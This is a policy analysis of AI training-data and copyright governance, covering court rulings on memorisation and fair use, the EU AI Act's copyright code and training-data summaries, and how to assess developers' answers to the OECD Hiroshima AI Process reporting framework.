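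The decision is of limited use against a general chatbot because ROSS's tool returned passages from existing opinions instead of generating text, and the company advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw. Lawyers still expect parties to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the "merger" doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

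American judges also disagree about whether lost licence fees for training count as harm. The trial judge in ROSS counted them and found the effect on "a potential market for AI training data" to be enough, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them. Chhabria considered the argument circular, because owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one.

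### Limiting memorisation

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments to test whether 14 models that anyone can download had memorised text from 200 books. Their basic test gives a model 50 tokens from a book and calculates the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers could extract nearly all of it by entering its first few words.

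In the team's early results, Llama was more likely than not to continue the text correctly for 42% of that novel, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The 42% figure doesn't rule out extracting the whole book, because the correct next words can be a model's most likely output even when their probability is below one half.

Two courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025 on whether a model's weights can contain a copy.

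| | GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | Getty Images v. Stability AI, London |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine German songs | Photographs |
| Evidence | Simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics | The image model learned from the photographs but did not store them |
| Ruling on the model | Memorised lyrics in the weights are copies, and the mining exception does not cover them | The weights are not an "infringing copy" |
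| Next stage | Judgment open to appeal | Getty received permission to appeal on this point |

Some of the difference comes from the evidence and claims before each court. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK, and was left arguing that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country. Measurements by Cooper and colleagues suggest that either description can be accurate, depending on the work, because the same Llama model holds almost all of one novel and almost none of another.

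If the Munich court is right, blocking the lyrics in a chatbot's answers does not end the infringement, because the copy is in the weights, and a company that offers those weights for download in Germany is distributing copies. Developers should therefore deduplicate before training and run extraction tests on the works that appear most often on the web, such as song lyrics, bestsellers and news agency reports, because averaging results over random documents would hide memorization of these works.

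### Blocking infringing outputs and answering complaints

An output filter compares a model's answer with an index of protected text before the user sees it, and blocks the answer if too many consecutive words match. A low limit blocks legitimate quotations and standard phrases, while a high one lets through whole verses of a song. Filters also miss close paraphrase, but they can still help a developer in court. Anthropic had placed filtering software between Claude and its users, and the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that any infringing text had reached users.

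A chatbot that looks up web pages can infringe copyright without memorising anything. Szpunar's opinion on this question bears directly on the Hungarian publisher's claim. He would let a chatbot report the facts in a news article, since publishers have no monopoly on news. In his view, Google may infringe if Gemini got past a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. He would hold the provider liable if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against such use.

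Some infringements will happen despite the safeguards, so rights holders need a way to complain. The newspaper should be able to send its article's web address and proof of ownership, and be told whether the dataset contains the article. If it does, the developer has the same choices as with the resident's deletion request. Before complaining, the newspaper has little information about whether its article was used, though the training-data summary that the EU requires may name its site.

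### The EU's more detailed version

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs. The copyright chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how providers can do this. The chapter addresses much the same issues as action 11's "appropriate safeguards", but it contains commitments that an assessor can check.

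| Step | What signatories commit to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Write, update and apply a single copyright policy | Publishing a summary is only encouraged |
| Acquisition | Do not evade paywalls when crawling; exclude sites that EU courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers | Ready-made datasets that others crawled for their own purposes |
| Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals | Copies on other sites or from earlier crawls |
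| Outputs | Use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing outputs, and forbid infringing uses in the terms of service | How much matching text is too much |
| Complaints | Name a contact and handle substantiated complaints diligently | Any fixed deadline, or payment |

Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory can follow the whole copyright chapter and still infringe copyright, for example by training on a pirated collection that it downloaded ready-made.

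The OECD has supported work on that gap. *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, an article on its AI policy site, summarises a January 2025 report by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The report proposes a voluntary code of conduct for data scraping that would cover both the "aggregators" who supply scraped data and those who use it, and perhaps a registry to monitor who follows the code. It also recommends standard contract terms, awareness campaigns and shared technical tools, including direct payment systems. The article presents these measures as consistent with the Hiroshima Code, so they would suit action 11 well.

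### The dispute over permission

Rights holders argue that developers copy whole works for profit and then sell products that compete with them. They add that an opt-out reverses the normal rule of copyright, under which anyone who wants to copy a work must first ask permission. Developers reply that an owner can now refuse with a few lines of text and then sell a licence to anyone who wants the material.

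The reply assumes that publishers can refuse. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, sees the same assumption in Szpunar's opinion and objects that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain. The objection is strong for a local newspaper that depends on Google for its readers, especially because Google's version of the new signal would also remove the newspaper from Gemini's grounded answers.

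Developers argue that models learn facts, grammar and style, which copyright does not protect, and that nobody could negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages. ROSS's lawyer also warned the Third Circuit (2026) that the ruling against the company "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution". Rights holders answer that developers can license large catalogues even if they cannot license every page, and that a model able to reproduce a novel has learned more than facts, grammar and style.

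Developers are right that licensing is impractical for forum posts and most small websites, whose owners are hard to find and have no system for selling licences. They are much less convincing about a bestselling novel, which has a known publisher and a price. Impracticality also does not justify using pirate libraries, since Anthropic itself showed that a developer can buy and scan millions of books.

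## Reporting on action 11 and judging the reports

Outsiders cannot see most of what a developer does with its training data. A newspaper can see a crawler's visits in its server logs, but it can learn which pages the developer later discarded, or whether anyone tested the model for memorised articles, only from what the developer publishes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary questionnaire on the Code (the reporting framework) so that developers can describe their practices in one public place. It launched the first version in February 2025 and version 2.0 in May 2026.

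### Filing a report

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an organisation must be based in an eligible country, answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. It must report again at least every 12 months. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the 2025 version takes about three to four hours. That is enough time to describe existing policies but not to audit a dataset.

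OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the answers, so a one-line reply with a working link passes. The OECD then publishes the report in full. On its register, *Browse Reports*, it warns that it does not verify submissions and that a listing does not certify compliance with the Code. Organisations must leave confidential information out of their reports, so a developer that treats its list of data sources as a trade secret will not include it. The OECD may ask for supporting material, which it does not publish.

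The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list of participants if the organisation's report proves inaccurate or its conduct does not match the report. OECD staff do not check for this, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a court case, a regulator or an employee.

### The questions on action 11

The OECD's 2025 questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has five questions on action 11, all open-ended. Each has a counterpart in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

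| Subject | 2025 | Version 2.0 | Form of the new answer | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality and bias | 2d | 7B | Free text | All roles |
| Intellectual property | 2e | 9, 9.A, 9.B | Tick-boxes, one set for training and one for outputs | Model and application developers |
| Privacy and leakage | 2f | 10, 10A | Tick-boxes and free text | All roles |
| Privacy policies | 3c | 17, 17.A | Yes, no or not applicable, with links | All roles |
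| Sources of training data | 3d | 18, 18.A | Tick-boxes and links | Model developers |

Under the new roles, a model developer trains models, an application developer builds products on them, and a deployer puts those products to use. A hospital that only deploys a chatbot can now skip the question on data sources without looking evasive. But an organisation may choose several roles, and question 9 has no field for stating which models or products an answer covers.

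Tick-box answers can be counted directly, whereas someone had to interpret the open answers of 2025 before counting them. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a post of 23 November 2026 on 31 reports filed under version 2.0, explains that readers can see how many organisations report a practice as well as how they carry it out. In another part of the form, 20 of 26 organisations that build or deploy AI agents report specific practices for identifying the risks (Russo and Choi, 2026, *Governing agentic AI*). The OECD could publish the same kind of count for crawler opt-outs.

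Not all the boxes are worth counting. Some in 9.A describe conduct an assessor can investigate, such as excluding material from large piracy sites, not bypassing technical protection, and respecting robots.txt. Others apply to almost any developer. One covers cleaning or "tokenization" of data "as part of a transformative data preparation process". Every developer of a language model tokenises text, and American judges use the word "transformative" when deciding whether copying is fair use. Another covers training that is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, which is a legal argument rather than a safeguard. A third covers consulting an intellectual property lawyer, which a developer may do to protect its own property.

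The first box in 9.B covers restrictions on intimate images, deepfakes or outputs too similar to copyrighted works, so a company that blocks only deepfakes could tick it. There is no box for licensing, deduplication or testing for memorisation. A developer that does all three has to write them under "Other", and may end up with fewer ticks than one that does none. Question 9 no longer requires a written description, so a copyright answer under version 2.0 can be less informative than an answer to the old 2e.

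Question 10 has a single checkbox for differential privacy, synthetic data and two other techniques. An organization that ticks it may have applied a mathematical privacy guarantee to the whole of training, or may only have used a few synthetic records in a test. Another box is for encryption, which protects stored data from theft but doesn't stop a model from repeating what it has learned. The assessor should go straight to the free text in 10A and look for leakage tests.

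### Who has filed

As of 30 November, the register listed 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026. The 2026 filers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, along with a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have never filed. Neither have Apple, DeepSeek or Stability AI, which were among the ten developers that the UK's data protection regulator named in October.

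When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. Fewer than half had done so by the end of November. Mistral AI, Amazon and SoftBank were among those that had not. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025 and SoftBank's from April 2025, so both reports have passed the 12-month limit. Both companies may simply be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

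Organisations are not legally required to report, so a missing report is weak evidence about how a company treats its data, but it leaves the assessor with less information.

### What the companies answered

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed reports on 15 April 2025 and again in 2026. The later reports are the better starting point for judging their current models. The 2025 answers are still useful because the questions were open-ended, so the answers show how much each company chose to disclose.

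| 2025 question | OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) | Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 2d, quality and bias | Filters out hateful, violent and abusive material and some personal information; does most of its effective testing and mitigation after the first stage of training | Refers to the "Model Report" on its website |
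| 2e, intellectual property | Excludes piracy sites it has identified and sites that opted out; deduplicates; trains refusals; filters outputs | Refers to the Model Report and a system card |
| 2f, privacy | Excludes sites that mainly aggregate personal information; trains refusals; lets users opt out of training | Refers to two parts of its website |
| 3c, privacy policies | Eight links | Refers to the same two parts |
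| 3d, data sources | General information in system cards | Refers to the Model Report |

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and limits.

OpenAI's answers are much more useful, but they have important gaps. Its reply to 2d deals mostly with harmful content, and OpenAI reasonably argues there that filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. The reply does not mention whether the filters reject some groups' writing more often than others', a fault that researchers found in Google's C4 dataset. The only figure in the five answers is the 30 days after which ChatGPT deletes temporary chats, which concerns a product setting, not the data gathered from the web. OpenAI says it keeps disclosure about data sources "at a high level" because of trade secrets.

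Linking saves Anthropic from maintaining two versions of the same text, and its transparency pages list the commitments, including the Code, that each practice supports. But the linked pages can change. The answer to 2d refers readers to "the latest information", so a reader in 2027 may not find what supported the answer in 2025. An assessor should save a dated copy of every linked page.

Google and ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, also filed in 2025. Both have since stated under a separate Japanese scheme that they would not answer rights holders who ask about individual web addresses, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*. The newspaper that published the care-home article could not find out from either company, by this route, whether its page was in the training data. Japan's government issued the scheme's principles in August 2026. They urge AI companies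 to disclose training data and cover foreign companies that offer services in Japan, as The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026) reports. Companies could file from 26 October, and five did so on the first day (春夏冬, 2026). The scheme is not binding, and the government office that receives the filings does not review them.

### Marking two answers

An assessor can mark an answer with five tests: whether it names a measure, says where the measure applies, separates practice from plans, gives a figure, and can be checked from outside. The table applies them to the two answers to 2e. The last column applies them to a passage from the later system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes. (CRFM is Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

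| Test | OpenAI's answer | Anthropic's answer | Claude 4 system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a measure | Yes, several | No | Yes: its crawler follows robots.txt practice |
| Says where it applies | Partly: gives the stage, but not the models or datasets | No | Yes: public web pages, for two named models |
| Separates practice from plans | Yes: describes current practice | No | Yes |
| Gives a figure | No | No | Only a cut-off date, March 2025 |
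| Can be checked | Partly | Only by following the links | Partly |

The last row is marked "Partly" because outsiders can check only some of what OpenAI reports. A website operator can check from its logs whether a crawler obeys robots.txt, and anyone can ask ChatGPT for a song's lyrics to see whether it reproduces them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how thoroughly it deduplicates or how many piracy sites it has identified. A company that had looked for very few piracy sites could truthfully give the same answer.

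The gap between Anthropic's two columns is a reason to mark the linked documents as well as the form. The system card in the last column cannot improve the mark for Anthropic's April 2025 answer, because that answer cited a different card, the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it suggests that the company had more to report than it did.

Anthropic's answer to 2e does not mention that the company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, which became public through a lawsuit. This is the most important fact about its data, and a high mark would not have revealed it either. The tests measure how informative an answer is, and a company can answer informatively about its present crawler while leaving out how it built an earlier collection. An assessor should therefore ask about the history of each dataset, including those that no current model uses.

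A developer could score well on all five tests without publishing its list of sources. It could state how many domains it excluded as piracy sites and on what date, what share of documents it removed as duplicates, and how often the finished model reproduced protected text in a test it describes.

### Comparing reports without ranking them

The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), covers 20 submissions. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the results, lists data filtering, fine-tuning and output moderation among the technical measures organisations report, and encryption and data minimisation among the privacy measures. It also finds that companies selling to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. That may suit their customers, but the care-home resident and the newspaper are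 not parties to those contracts.

Bogen and colleagues studied the framework for Brookings, a US think tank. They see value in its flexibility but conclude that it makes the reports harder to compare and leaves their purpose and audience uncertain. The reports also vary a good deal in length. For example, ABEJA's 2025 report is 10 pages long and Amazon's is 23.

Participants defend flexible reporting partly because respondents range from schools and small firms to the largest developers, and one set of detailed requirements would fit few of them. Some told the OECD that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Nicolas Miailhe and others argue in a 2025 post, listed on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, that voluntary reporting can adapt as the technology changes. Version 2.0 somewhat supports this view, since the OECD revised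 the form within about 15 months. Salesforce, a participant, writes in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that reporting has a commercial benefit.

They object strongly to ranking, arguing that a league table could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. The first point is a good one. If one company reports that its model leaked personal details in 2% of tests and another reports no tests at all, a careless ranking would rate the second company higher.

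But this objection applies only to bad scoring, and the reports can still be compared. A marking scheme that gives credit for publishing a figure, whatever the figure is, would reward the company that reported the leaks. The OECD can leave the marking to outsiders, who need no permission to mark a public document. Participants also have an interest in how the form is designed, and IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft contributed to the OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0. That does not show that Microsoft wrote the weaker boxes, and people who have to fill in a form often know best which questions do not work.

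### Stronger disclosure tests

Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer on the same set of indicators. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. CRFM had changed some of the indicators and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive.

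On how developers acquire data, the index gives Anthropic 1 and OpenAI 0, the reverse of what their answers to 2e would suggest. OpenAI's score is based on its system card. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the card as mentioning public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. Anthropic's card has similar categories but adds data Anthropic generated itself, specifies that the users had opted in, and describes the crawler. The difference between a 0 and a 1 is small here, but the index applies the same standard to every company and prints the passage it judged, so readers can assess the score themselves.

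The EU has gone further by making disclosure compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a training-data summary, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content on an official template, as Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. For scraped material, large providers are asked to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. A national newspaper's site may well appear, but a small local paper's could easily be left off. Even the owner of a listed site learns nothing about individual articles, because the template requires aggregated, narrative information rather than a list of works, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

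Models already on the EU market on 2 August 2025 need no summary until 2 August 2027, as Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) notes. Regulators have been able to enforce the duty for newer models since 2 August 2026. An assessor who finds no summary should therefore first check when the model entered the EU market. The law firm article on Mondaq points out that these grace periods do not rule out private lawsuits.

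In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that such summaries will make companies accountable, because they don't reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. The objection applies strongly to data quality. A list of domains would show that a developer collected text from a forum, but not that its filter threw out most of the posts in African American English. The objection applies less to copyright, because a publisher first needs to know whether the developer took anything from its site. For action 11, the two kinds of document complement each other, since the EU summary covers sources and question 7B covers how the developer selected and cleaned the data.

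### Using EU evidence in an OECD report

A developer that already complies with the EU rules has much of the material for an OECD report. In June 2026 the *Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA* (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and its code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions touch on requirements in the EU rules, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Taken together, these figures mean that about 46% of all the questions align at least partly:

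$$0.80 \times 0.58 \approx 0.46$$

Questions 9.A and 9.B closely match the EU code on copyright. Their boxes correspond, at least in part, to all five of the code's copyright measures, which IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) lists. A signatory to the code can attach the same copyright policy and crawler records to its answers, and an assessor can ask for them when a company ticks the boxes without explanation.

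The reuse works in only one direction. The OECD warns that taking part in the reporting does not amount to compliance with any other framework. A developer that ticks "public documentation" under question 18 still has to complete the EU's template.
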